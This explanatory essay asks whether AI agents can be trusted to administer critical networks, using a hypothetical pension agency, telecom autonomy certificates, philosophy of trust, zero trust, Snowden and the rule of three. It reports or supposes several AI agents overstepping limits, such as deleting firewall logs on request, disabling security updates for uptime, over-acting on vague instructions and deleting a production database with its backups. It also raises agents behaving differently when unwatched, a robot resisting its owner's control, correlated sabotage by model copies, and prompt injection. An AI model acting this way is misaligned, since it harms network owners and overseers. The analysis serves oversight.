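# Whether AI Systems Can Be Trusted with Administrative Control of Critical Networks

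## What administrative control of a critical network is

Administrative control of a network is the authority to change its configuration, decide who may do what on it, and determine what records it keeps. System administrators, network engineers and control-room staff have traditionally held this authority. Governments and companies are now deciding how much of it to give to AI systems, including on networks that carry power, payments and public services.

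A critical network is a computer or control network whose failure would interrupt an essential service such as power, water, communications, payments or government. Some consist of ordinary office computers and servers. Others include operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and turbines. Robert M. Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that digital systems replaced mechanical controls over the past forty years and that isolated plant networks acquired internet-protocol connections over the past thirty. A path may therefore run from an office computer to a turbine controller, and whoever administers the office computers may control part of that path.

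The AI systems in question are agents, which plan and take actions through software tools. They are usually built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), lists an agent's parts as a model, tools, outside data, a memory and a planning routine. Someone gives the agent privileges and a goal, which can be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", and the agent works out the steps.

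It also matters whom the agent is working for. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Communication Networks* that one agent may run across several devices, act for different principals and delegate work to other agents, so a network address no longer shows who is acting or under what authority. One of their examples is an agent that diagnoses network faults, requests measurements and reconfigures resources.

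### What an administrator can do that a user cannot

A hypothetical benefits agency pays pensions and unemployment support over a network of 40,000 machines. Its staff make 100,000 configuration changes a year, about 400 every working day. They install patches, open and close firewall ports, renew certificates, and add new employees to the right groups. The agency is considering whether to let an AI agent patch and reconfigure the network alone.

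A caseworker at the agency is a user. She can open claimants' files, correct an address and approve payments up to a limit. She can do real harm by leaking thousands of records or paying a friend. But she cannot change the permission system that stops her from going over her limit, the log that shows which files she opened, or the backup that lets the agency restore whatever she deletes.

An administrator can change all of them. He can raise the caseworker's limit or his own, edit the log, and switch off the backup job until the last good copy expires. Administrative control therefore differs in kind from other access, however broad, because its holder can change the means by which anyone would check on him. Giving a user access to more files increases the damage she could do, while giving her administrative control also makes it less likely that anyone will notice the damage or be able to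 undo it. A spotless log is weaker evidence of good conduct for an administrator than for a caseworker, because the administrator could have edited it.

None of this requires a malicious administrator. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The scenario applies directly to the benefits agency, where "patching" sounds like a modest thing to delegate, but write access broad enough to patch everything can easily allow an agent to delete logs too. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* identifies altered files, changed access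 controls and deleted audit trails as the consequences of failure that the agencies had in mind, and the last two damage the checks on an administrator.

Careful organisations split these powers. They send logs to a machine that the ordinary administrator cannot write to, and they give someone else control of the backups. But someone still has to administer the log machine, and if the organisation gives that job to the same agent, the powers are no longer split. How much control an organisation has given away therefore depends on which powers it has given to the same administrator, and the number of machines is a poor guide.

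### Five rungs of authority

Authority over a network comes in degrees. Five degrees cover most arrangements, and the example of a single security patch for the benefits agency's payment servers shows how they differ.

| Rung | What the agent may do | If no human responds |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Inspect the servers and report that they lack the patch | Nothing changes |
| Propose | Write the plan, which a human then carries out | Nothing changes |
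| Act after approval | Install the patch once a human has agreed | Nothing changes |
| Act unless vetoed | Announce the patch, wait a set time, then install it | The patch goes in |
| Act alone | Install the patch, and perhaps report it afterwards | The patch goes in |

The right-hand column changes between "act after approval" and "act unless vetoed". Below that line a busy or absent human means delay; above it, a busy or absent human means consent. (How carefully people approve what a machine puts in front of them is another matter, and not an encouraging one.)

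A less visible change comes earlier, between "propose" and "act after approval". An agent that only reads and proposes needs no power to alter anything, so an attacker who takes it over can mislead the staff but cannot change a server. An agent that acts after approval already holds the credentials to make changes, so how much protection the approval gives depends on whether separate software enforces it or the agent is merely instructed to wait.

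An agent's rung is set separately for each kind of change. The benefits agency could let an agent patch desktop computers on its own, propose firewall changes, and only read the payment database. But an agent that can grant permissions on its own can move itself to any rung for every other kind of change, so the ladder limits an agent only while somebody else decides its rungs.

### The automation that networks already trust

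Machines have long acted on critical networks without a person approving each action. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if the readings cross a set threshold. Automatic generation control software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady. On office networks, administrators schedule scripts that run the same commands on thousands of machines overnight. Anyone who objects in principle to machines acting without such approval has to object to these systems too.

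Relays and scripts are acceptable because engineers fix their behaviour in advance. An engineer can write down a relay's inputs, its threshold and every one of its few possible actions, and test them. Fixed behaviour can still cause harm. A relay with the wrong setting trips a healthy line, and a faulty script can break all 40,000 of the agency's machines by morning. But the relay cannot respond to an overload by rewriting the settings of the relay next to it, because no engineer gave it that action.

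An agent can take any action its credentials and tools permit, and it chooses which to take as it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, partly because a model's output involves chance. They also warn that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because updates require reboots. A script that installs updates every Tuesday cannot do this. Engineers can read the script's commands before it runs, but with an agent they can read only the goal and permissions and must infer what it will do.

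TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), from the telecom industry's main association for such standards, grades networks from Level 0, where people do every changing task by hand, to Level 5, full autonomy. At Level 1 the system carries out a preconfigured, repetitive subtask. At Level 2 it follows static rules for particular units. At Level 3 it follows policies that operators can reprogram, and people share in the analysis and decisions. At Level 4 an AI model generates the rules, and the system observes, analyses, decides and executes, while people still help set the goal, which the industry calls the "intent". At Level 5 the system does all of this without people, including setting the goal, in every scenario.

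These levels describe who does the work, so they match the five rungs only loosely. Under TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management, the system handles at least 90% of sub-scenarios automatically, but certain repairs still need manual review. In terms of the rungs, that system acts alone on most faults and after approval on some.

### What operators had handed over by late 2026

Telecom operators have the best public record, but their Level 4 certificates are easy to misread. Each certificate covers one operation in one part of a network rather than the whole network, according to Telecoms Tech News (2026). An example is fault management on the radio access network, the part that links phones to masts. Australia's NBN Co, working with the equipment maker Ericsson, earned the country's first certificate in June 2026 for handling atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio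 signals and degrades fixed wireless service. Ericsson says an AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and generates and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback and no human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The agent therefore has real authority, but only over the response to one weather effect, and Ericsson's wording leaves open what happens outside the standard flow.

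Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* reports a similarly specific Malaysian certificate, which covers three of five categories of radio fault. The operator, Digital Nasional Berhad, has kept human supervision and says those three categories make up 98% of its daily incidents.

TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that TM Forum counted 53 such certificates across 20 operators, up from 15 across six a year earlier, with 87% of them in Asia. The evidence behind them varies in quality. Operators first score themselves with a TM Forum tool, and TM Forum then offers an independent audit of the result. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that TM Forum has found the tool too subjective and is revising it. TM Forum (2026) did not announce a partnership to add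 tests on live networks until March 2026, and the partnership covers only operators in China.

Levels are much lower across whole companies, and estimates of them conflict. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, and the association places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. A study by the consultancy Accenture, cited by Fierce Network, found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. The two accounts cannot both be right if they use the same scale. A research firm that tracks 50 operators, cited by Telecoms Tech News, found that none had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

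TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes current agent deployments as analysing data, identifying faults and recommending actions, with deciding and acting independently as the longer-term ambition. These deployments amount to "read only" and "propose", with certified exceptions. Even the exceptions cover a limited part of administrative control. Correcting for weather and repairing radio faults are configuration changes, as were the roughly 30,000 antenna adjustments that T-Mobile's technology chief credits to its autonomous network during a January 2026 winter storm. None of these accounts describes an agent granting permissions or managing the logs.

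Outside telecoms, public statements are broader and less detailed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners open their guidance by stating that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". The statement is worth taking seriously because it comes from six security agencies, but they don't specify an operator or a rung, and it would be true even if all of those agents only read logs. The same agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. On energy, Lee writes that early adopters are putting AI controllers into operations and that some are "exploring" agents in battery, solar and wind farms. He names no sites, and his company sells the monitoring he recommends.

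Government plans go furthest beyond documented practice. In April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years (The National, *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, 2026). By late November the cabinet had approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, with a first group of 17 partners (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). The work under way was smaller. Middle East AI News lists four operational agents unveiled in May and 90-day sprints, starting in June, in which 50 federal bodies were to build their own.

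The 50% figure is also open to interpretation. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says the target is achievable if it means AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, and that trust, governance and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The target appears to concern services and processes, such as handling a claim, which is a different job from administering the network that carries the claim.

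In the Emirati reports, the closest example of administrative control of a critical network comes from HelpAG, a private security company. *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it launched more than 20 agents in its security operations centre in six months, that other agents supervise them, and that a human has final accountability. The article does not specify what the agents are allowed to change.

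The benefits agency is considering much more than any of this. Its agent would act alone on all 40,000 machines, with patching privileges that could well extend to the logs. Some operator may already have granted an agent this much control without announcing it, and the Five Eyes statement does not rule this out. But the agency has no published precedent to follow.

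## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The benefits agency's managers have no precedent to copy, so they must judge the agent for themselves, and they will probably ask whether they trust it. That question mixes up reliance, trust and trustworthiness. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform, without assuming that it is obliged to. Trust is accepting vulnerability to another's competence and intentions. Trustworthiness is having the properties that would warrant that trust. People can fail to trust someone who is trustworthy, or place great trust in a fraudster.

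Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Someone who trusts is open to harm and counts on the other party being able and willing to do what they are trusted to do. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters why the other party is willing, and whether anyone can trust a machine depends largely on the answer.

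### What trust adds to reliance

Much of the modern debate starts from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier. She distinguishes trust, which means counting on someone's good will, from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were counting only on his habits. Similarly, shoppers may rely on a grocer's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves, but they trust him only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

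Baier also explains why administrators are a difficult case. People hand over things they value because they need help looking after them, and whoever looks after a thing is usually in the best position to damage it. She therefore models trust on entrusting, in which one party gives another the care of something and some discretion about how to care for it. Even small errands need discretion, since a child sent to post a letter may find the mailboxes sealed for security, as people in Washington once did on Inauguration Day.

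The discretion that comes with trust has limits, and Baier thinks normal people can recognize the cues that mark them. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. An AI agent that cleans up the firewall logs while installing a patch has exceeded its discretion in much the same way.

Good will is probably not what distinguishes trust from reliance, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel any good will towards them. A confidence trickster also relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. The philosopher Karen Jones defended a good-will account of trust but later gave it up. She came to think that a narrow reading of "good will" excludes too much, while a broad one covers almost any positive motive.

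The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trust by self-interest instead. In his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, as quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he says that I trust you because you value "the continuation of our relationship" and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account. He calls this "encapsulated interest". This fits the agency's relationship with a software vendor fairly well, since the vendor wants the contract renewed.

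The standard objection to Hardin concerns a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has encapsulated most of their interests in his own, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why he treated them well. Similarly, a vendor that hides a security flaw until after the renewal date does so because it wants to keep the customer.

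Katherine Hawley explains trust in terms of commitment rather than motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but the person never committed to providing them and so betrays nobody by bringing none. In *How to be trustworthy* (2019), Hawley accordingly treats trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments.

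If trustworthiness means keeping commitments, then honest people can lack it. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes the terribly nice person who cannot refuse a request and so misses deadlines, and the overconfident one who overestimates his skills. She also notes the opposite vice, the over-caution of people who avoid ever committing themselves. An agent that maintains servers can have either fault without any ill will. It may accept every maintenance ticket and report all of them closed, including the ones it botched, or it may decline every ticket with a conceivable risk and leave the servers unpatched.

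Some disappointments are the truster's own fault. If Hawley expects a colleague to remind her about a meeting, but the colleague never agreed to, failing to remind her does not make the colleague untrustworthy. The agency could make the same mistake by assuming that an agent deployed to patch servers will also warn it about expiring certificates. Somebody has to specify the agent's duties in writing before anyone can reasonably complain that it has neglected them.

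In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, Onora O'Neill argues that more trust is a foolish aim, although politicians and companies often say they want to rebuild it. The people who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff trusted too much. She wants "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which requires judging how trustworthy people are in particular respects. In the Holberg Prize's interview with her, *What ought we do?*, she calls trust "the response" and says trustworthiness is the more important of the two. On this view, managers would learn about their staff from a survey showing that 80% of the agency's staff trust the agent, but they would still have to find out how trustworthy the agent is.

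### Two working models

Organisational researchers needed a concept of trust they could measure, and in 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published a model that management scholars still use widely. They define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness depends on judgements of the other party's ability to do the job, its benevolence (whether it wants good things for the truster, apart from what it gains) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles the truster accepts).

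The judgements can differ for the same person, as with a gifted engineer who skips the change log because he finds it tedious and so scores high on ability but low on integrity. The clause about monitoring matters especially for administrators, because they can edit the logs used to monitor them.

John Lee and Katrina See adapted this work to machines in their 2004 article *Trust in Automation*. Their three headings are performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether the method suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They want trust to be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to use automation where it fails, and too little leads them to ignore automation that works. They also want trust to have what they call resolution, meaning that a difference in capability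 should produce a difference in trust. A manager who feels equally comfortable with an agent that gets 99% of changes right and one that gets 99.99% right has poor resolution. On the agency's 100,000 changes a year, the first agent makes 1,000 mistakes and the second makes 10.

Mayer and colleagues consider the trusted party's own benevolence, which Lee and See replace with the designer's purpose. This makes sense for a protective relay, which has no aims apart from the ones its engineers built in. It is less reliable for an agent, which may pursue something slightly different from what its developer intended. For example, an agent built to keep networks healthy may pursue uptime at the expense of security updates.

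### The argument that people can rely on AI but not trust it

Some philosophers think trust is the wrong concept to apply to AI systems. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI proposed that trustworthiness should extend to the technology itself, as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020) objects in *In AI We Trust* that nobody can trust the technology at all. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medicine, arguing that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

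Ryan begins by conceding that people can have confidence in an AI system and be vulnerable to what it does, and that the system can be competent.

1. Trusting someone takes more than predicting what they will do. It means expecting them to act from good will, or from a commitment to the person who trusts them, which is why a breach can amount to betrayal.
2. Good will requires the capacity to care, and AI has no feelings with which to care.
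3. A commitment requires a party that can bear responsibility for breaking it, and AI cannot bear responsibility.
4. So people can rely on AI, but they cannot trust it.

The support for premise 1 comes mainly from ordinary reactions. A computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the couch all disappoint their owners, and none of them betrays anyone. Ryan also discusses an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani orders it to run a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses and resists his attempts to take control. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to speak of betrayal, since the robot's programming left it no alternative. (A network owner might worry less about how Tavani ought to feel than about a machine that fights him for the wheel.)

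Philosophers resist premise 1 in two main ways. On what Ryan calls the "rational" account, trust is just a favourable prediction. Ryan objects that women would then have to call a sexist boss trustworthy even if he behaved well only for fear of legal sanctions, and the objection seems right as far as ordinary usage goes. Mark Coeckelbergh argues instead that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. The betrayal test has exceptions even among people, though. Parents may lend a teenager the car, half expecting him to abuse the privilege, because they hope it will make him more responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if he does abuse it, they will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed. Most people would still say that the parents trusted him.

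Premise 2 is dated in one respect. Ryan discusses only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one limited task, and treats more general systems as speculative. He says that artificial agents act on criteria and rules set by their designers. That describes a fraud detector better than a language-model agent, whose behaviour comes largely from training and can surprise the people who trained it. But surprising behaviour is not evidence of feeling, so the premise can still hold for these newer systems.

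The larger problem is that trust may not require feeling. Jones, whose good-will account Ryan uses, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and she counted firms and government bodies as agents. A bank has no feelings about its depositors, yet Ryan allows that people may trust organisations. He could reply that trusting a bank just means trusting the people in it, a position he reports without clearly adopting. This would save the premise that trust requires feeling, but it would also mean that much everyday talk about trusting institutions is really about trusting the people in them.

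Premise 3 is the hardest to refute. In the most developed attempt to work around it, Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg proposed "contractual trust" in 2021 as the right notion for AI. A contract, in their sense, is any stated behaviour that a user expects a model to maintain, such as a given accuracy on a given kind of data, or protection of private information. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can maintain the contract. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. On their account, one can test whether trust is warranted by changing how trustworthy the model is and seeing whether the user's trust changes too. If the agency secretly swapped in a worse agent and the managers' confidence didn't change, that confidence probably came from something else, such as marketing.

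This account is useful, but it doesn't refute Ryan. The model never agreed to the contract and cannot answer for breaching it. When it fails, the user complains to whoever supplied it. The contractual trust that Jacovi and colleagues describe looks very much like relying on a model to meet a specification, and a defender of premise 3 could accept all of it as reliance.

Jeff Buechner and Tavani argue that trust can extend to machines because people trust whole networks of others without picking out individuals in advance, and some members of those networks can be artificial. One of their examples is an eBay auction. Ryan replies that users trust the company to protect them from fraud and merely rely on its website and algorithms to work. Ryan's description seems more natural, and it keeps responsibility with people who can bear it.

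So the conclusion holds if trust requires a party that can bear responsibility, but is doubtful if it requires only an agent with aims and a stated job. The dispute is partly about what "trust" means, and a network owner still needs to know something about what an agent is disposed to do.

### What the dispute changes for a network owner

The owner of a network needs evidence about the dispositions of an agent with administrative control, even if Ryan is right that those dispositions don't count as motives and that nothing the agent does could be a betrayal. A performance record can seem sufficient because most of the philosophers' examples of reliance concern simple objects. A person who relies on a lift needs only its maintenance record. The agent, however, has discretion, and might behave well while somebody checks its work and differently when nobody does. A record gathered entirely under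 observation would not reveal this.

Whether people can trust AI agents or only rely on them affects the case for monitoring. Beyond some point, the more an employer monitors an employee, the less she trusts him, and he may resent it. Employers accept some risk from their staff partly out of respect for them. If people only rely on AI agents, the agency can record every command and repeat every test without damaging a relationship or insulting anyone. Close monitoring still takes time and money, but "we trust it" is a much weaker reason for not checking an agent's work than for not checking a colleague's.

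Ryan worries that describing AI as trustworthy lets developers and operators avoid responsibility for what it does. If the agent cannot bear responsibility, a person or company must accept it in advance, so that people know where to direct a complaint. Legal liability is a separate subject, but before any dispute arises, managers can ask who is making the promise when a vendor describes its agent as trustworthy.

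### "Trusted" in the security engineer's sense

Security engineers use the word "trusted" in a way that sounds almost backwards to everyone else. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy (the rules about who may do what), and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. Anderson gives the example of a US National Security Agency (NSA) employee caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because his position let him do the damage, but not trustworthy.

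In this sense, "trusted" describes a component's position in the system and does not imply that the component is trustworthy. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria from the 1980s, called everything that enforces a system's security policy its "trusted computing base". Designers try to keep that base small because a failure in any part of it can have serious consequences.

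At the benefits agency, the administrator is a trusted component with respect to the logs because he can alter them, and the caseworker is not. An AI agent also becomes a trusted component when someone issues it credentials that can alter the logs, whether or not anyone at the agency has confidence in it. Managers who give the agent full credentials for a trial period have therefore made it a trusted component before finding out whether it is trustworthy, even if they think they have yet to decide whether to trust it.

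The engineer's definition also avoids much of the reliance-only argument, because it requires no feelings, commitments or betrayal, only the capacity to cause harm by failing. Baier's account includes that vulnerability too, but adds confidence that the harm won't happen. An organisation can easily give an agent the capacity to cause harm without having any grounds for that confidence.

### What zero trust removes and what it leaves

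Many organisations now say they run their networks on "zero trust", a phrase that suggests they have eliminated the need for trust. The standard reference is Special Publication 800-207, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in August 2020. Older networks commonly checked users and devices at the perimeter, then let them move fairly freely inside. NIST's architecture removes that freedom, and it does not trust a device or account merely because it is on the office network or belongs to the organisation.

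A component called the policy engine decides whether to allow each request for a resource. It checks who is making the request, which device they are using and what condition the device is in against the organisation's rules. A second component, the policy administrator, then opens or closes the connection by instructing an enforcement point, which the traffic passes through. An attacker who steals a caseworker's laptop therefore no longer gets free access to the building's servers.

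This is an improvement, and it applies to agents as well, but it still requires trust, in the engineer's sense, in the policy engine, the store of identities it consults, the enforcement points, and whoever can configure them. NIST warns that an administrator with access to the policy engine's rules could make unapproved changes or disruptive mistakes, and it recommends logging and auditing those changes.

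Suppose the agency's agent asks to open a firewall port. The policy engine approves the request because the agent's credentials are valid, its server is healthy, and the rules allow it to open ports. This check confirms that the request came from the agent and that the agent has permission, but not that opening the port is a good idea or that the agent wasn't acting on text an attacker planted in a file. If the agency also puts the agent in charge of the policy engine, the agent can rewrite the rules that apply to its own requests.

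NIST anticipated some of this. A short passage in the same document covers AI and other software agents that administer security, and describes how they should prove their identity as an open question. NIST warns that an attacker might induce such an agent to perform a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform. An agent may also have weaker authentication requirements than a person, such as a single key where a human administrator would need two separate proofs of identity.

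### Human administrators as the comparison

Critical networks already rely on human administrators as trusted components, even though they sometimes make mistakes, take bribes or hold grudges. A standard for AI administrators that every human administrator would also fail is too strict to be useful. It is more helpful to ask why employers trust human administrators and how much of that trust would remain if an AI agent did the job. That trust rests mainly on vetting, sanctions, reputation, shared interests, the small number of administrators and the limits on what each can do.

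Vetting checks a person's past for debts, convictions, false references and divided loyalties. An agent has no comparable past, but it can be tested far more extensively than a job applicant. The agency could run the same agent through 10,000 simulated outages, then change one detail and run them all again. However, a model update can replace the agent with an untested one, a problem that does not arise with a human administrator. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vetting still probably carries over to agents better than any of the other grounds for trust, provided the agency repeats it after every update.

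Sanctions that deter human administrators are poorly suited to AI agents. An administrator knows before wiping the backups that he could lose his job and pension and possibly go to prison. An operator can switch an agent off or a developer can retrain it, but neither is a punishment in the ordinary sense, and nobody has shown that the prospect would deter an agent as prison deters a person. The effective sanctions fall on the developer and the operator, who may then take more care.

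Reputation works differently for AI systems than for human administrators, but no less well. An administrator's reputation spreads slowly, through references and gossip, and a bad employer can suppress it. All copies of a model share one record, so if a Danish water company publicly reports a failure, that is immediately evidence about the copy running in a benefits agency. However, the record is for a particular version with particular tools and instructions, and the agency should give it less weight when any of those differ.

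An AI agent shares few interests with the agency whose network it administers. The human administrator wants to keep his job and has to face his colleagues, and his mother may draw one of the pensions that the network pays. Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest depends on interests of this kind, but an agent has no evident stake in the agency's survival or in the relationship continuing. Its developer has such a stake, so the account can support some trust in the developer, although the developer's interests differ from the agency's at certain points.

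The least obvious ground for trust is the number of administrators. Suppose the agency employs 60, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 6%, and the chance that two or more do is under 0.2%. The agency should therefore expect an occasional rogue, but he would usually have 59 honest colleagues who might notice.

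If copies of one model fill all 60 posts, and the model has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that leads it to sabotage the network that year, the chance of any sabotage falls from 6% to 0.1%. That is a serious advantage. But if sabotage happens, all 60 copies are likely to take part, leaving no colleague to raise the alarm. This is a common-mode failure, in which many components fail together because they share one cause. An agency that could survive one rogue administrator but not 60 might reasonably prefer the arrangement with the 6% risk.

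The comparison is somewhat too favourable to both the human administrators and the model. The humans are not fully independent, since they share managers, training and bad habits, and one can recruit another. The 1 in 1,000 figure for the model is invented. Employers have long experience of how often administrators go wrong, though they rarely publish it, but nobody has similar experience with an agent that has full control of a critical network.

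### Snowden and the NSA's plan to replace its administrators

The best-known failure of trust in a system administrator led within weeks to a plan to replace administrators with machines. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing classified documents about American surveillance that Edward Snowden had copied from the NSA. Snowden held a top-secret clearance and had worked for private contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, including as a system administrator. That same month, the inspector general of the federal personnel office told senators that there may have been problems with his most recent background investigation, which a private company had carried out in 2011.

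Snowden's job gave him cover as well as access. The NSA's chief technology officer, Lonny Anderson, told the American broadcaster NPR that September that moving sensitive documents had been part of Snowden's duties. A colleague who saw him moving them would have seen an administrator doing his job. Better, zero-trust identity checks would have confirmed that he was Snowden and that he had permission.

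In August 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a cybersecurity conference in New York that the agency was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent". It had about 1,000 of them. He said the agency had put people in charge of moving data and securing networks when machines would probably do those jobs better, and that automation would make the networks faster and easier to defend. He added that the agency had planned some of this before Edward Snowden's leaks and was now speeding it up.

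With a tenth as many administrators, each as likely to leak as before, the agency would expect a tenth as many leakers. But somebody would still have to configure the automation, and each of the 100 or so remaining administrators would control more of the network than any of the 1,000 had. The plan would have concentrated trust in them and in the people who wrote the software. It is also a poor precedent for AI agents, because the automation available in 2013 consisted largely of scripts and management tools that followed engineers' instructions. The plan mostly took discretion away from people without giving it to a machine.

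Alexander had also told Congress that the agency was introducing a two-person rule, under which one administrator could not extract certain data alone. The rule works because a different person may refuse a request that the first would approve. If each of two administrators would approve one in 100 improper requests, and their lapses are independent, both will approve one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model with the same blind spot might both approve nearly one in 100, so the second copy would add very little protection.

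Whether Snowden was untrustworthy depends partly on who was trusting him. He broke his commitments to the NSA, but he also exposed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court ruled unlawful in 2020. Baier observes that conspiracies need trust as much as friendships do, and that destroying trust can be morally proper. A human administrator may refuse or report an improper order, which protects the public from the network's owner. An agent that carries out every authorised instruction offers no such protection, but one that followed its own view of the public interest would be harder for any owner, including an honest one, to rely on.

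The NSA fell short of what Alexander had announced. In a 2016 report on the agency's security reforms, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. The agency could not say how many it had started with, because it had kept the list in a spreadsheet that had become corrupted. The government released a redacted version of the report after *The New York Times* sued for it.

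## How much evidence of competence is enough

The benefits agency's managers need to know whether the agent can do the job and what it is disposed to do once it has it. Ability is easier to test, because they can give the agent changes to make and count the failures, but the number of changes they would have to test is a difficulty.

### What a competent administrator does

Competence is how reliably a system does its assigned task in the conditions it will meet. For a network administrator, this starts with making correct changes. *NetArena* (2025), a set of network-automation tests, treats a repair as safe only if it improves the network's state without introducing new problems. This definition is sensible because a command can do what the administrator intended and still break something else.

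A competent administrator has to know which systems depend on which others. For example, a pension agency's payment server might check its certificates against an old machine that nobody has touched since 2019. An agent that shuts down that machine because it seems unused will stop pension payments.

An AI system also has to recognise when it doesn't know enough to act. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zimo Ji and colleagues gave coding agents vague instructions for operations work, the agents did more than they should have in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

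Finally, a competent administrator fails safely. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) takes its version of this from the safety standard ISO 21448. Under that standard, engineers define the conditions a system can handle, and the system detects when it has left them and falls back to something safe. On a network, that usually means leaving the old configuration running and calling someone.

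PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, suffered a failure of the last two kinds in 2026. An agent doing a routine task found that its credentials didn't match and deleted the production database and the backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* dates the incident to May, while other reports put it in April. The company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. A human administrator with the wrong password would normally have asked for the right one. But the incident doesn't establish a failure rate, because nobody has counted the routine tasks that similar agents finished without deleting anything.

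### The rule of three

Suppose the agency will tolerate one catastrophic change per century, meaning one that stops payments and that staff cannot reverse within days. An agent that makes 100,000 changes a year makes 10 million in a century, so at most 1 in 10 million of its changes may be catastrophic.

Let p be the probability that any one change is catastrophic, and assume that p stays the same and that the changes are independent. The probability of n changes in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The managers want the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

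(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

After n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were higher, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

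To get 3/n down to 1 in 10 million, the agency needs 30 million failure-free changes, or 300 years of operation.

| Clean record | Changes | Upper bound on the failure rate | Catastrophes the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | Three a year |
| 10 years | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | One every three years or so |
| 30 years | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | One a decade |
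| 300 years | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | One a century |

A perfect first year can't rule out a system that averages nearly three catastrophes a year, though the true rate may be far lower. Making changes faster doesn't help. If the agency doubled its pace, it would reach 30 million changes in half the time, but each century would contain twice as many chances to fail. One catastrophe during the trial would raise the number of changes required from 30 million to about 47 million.

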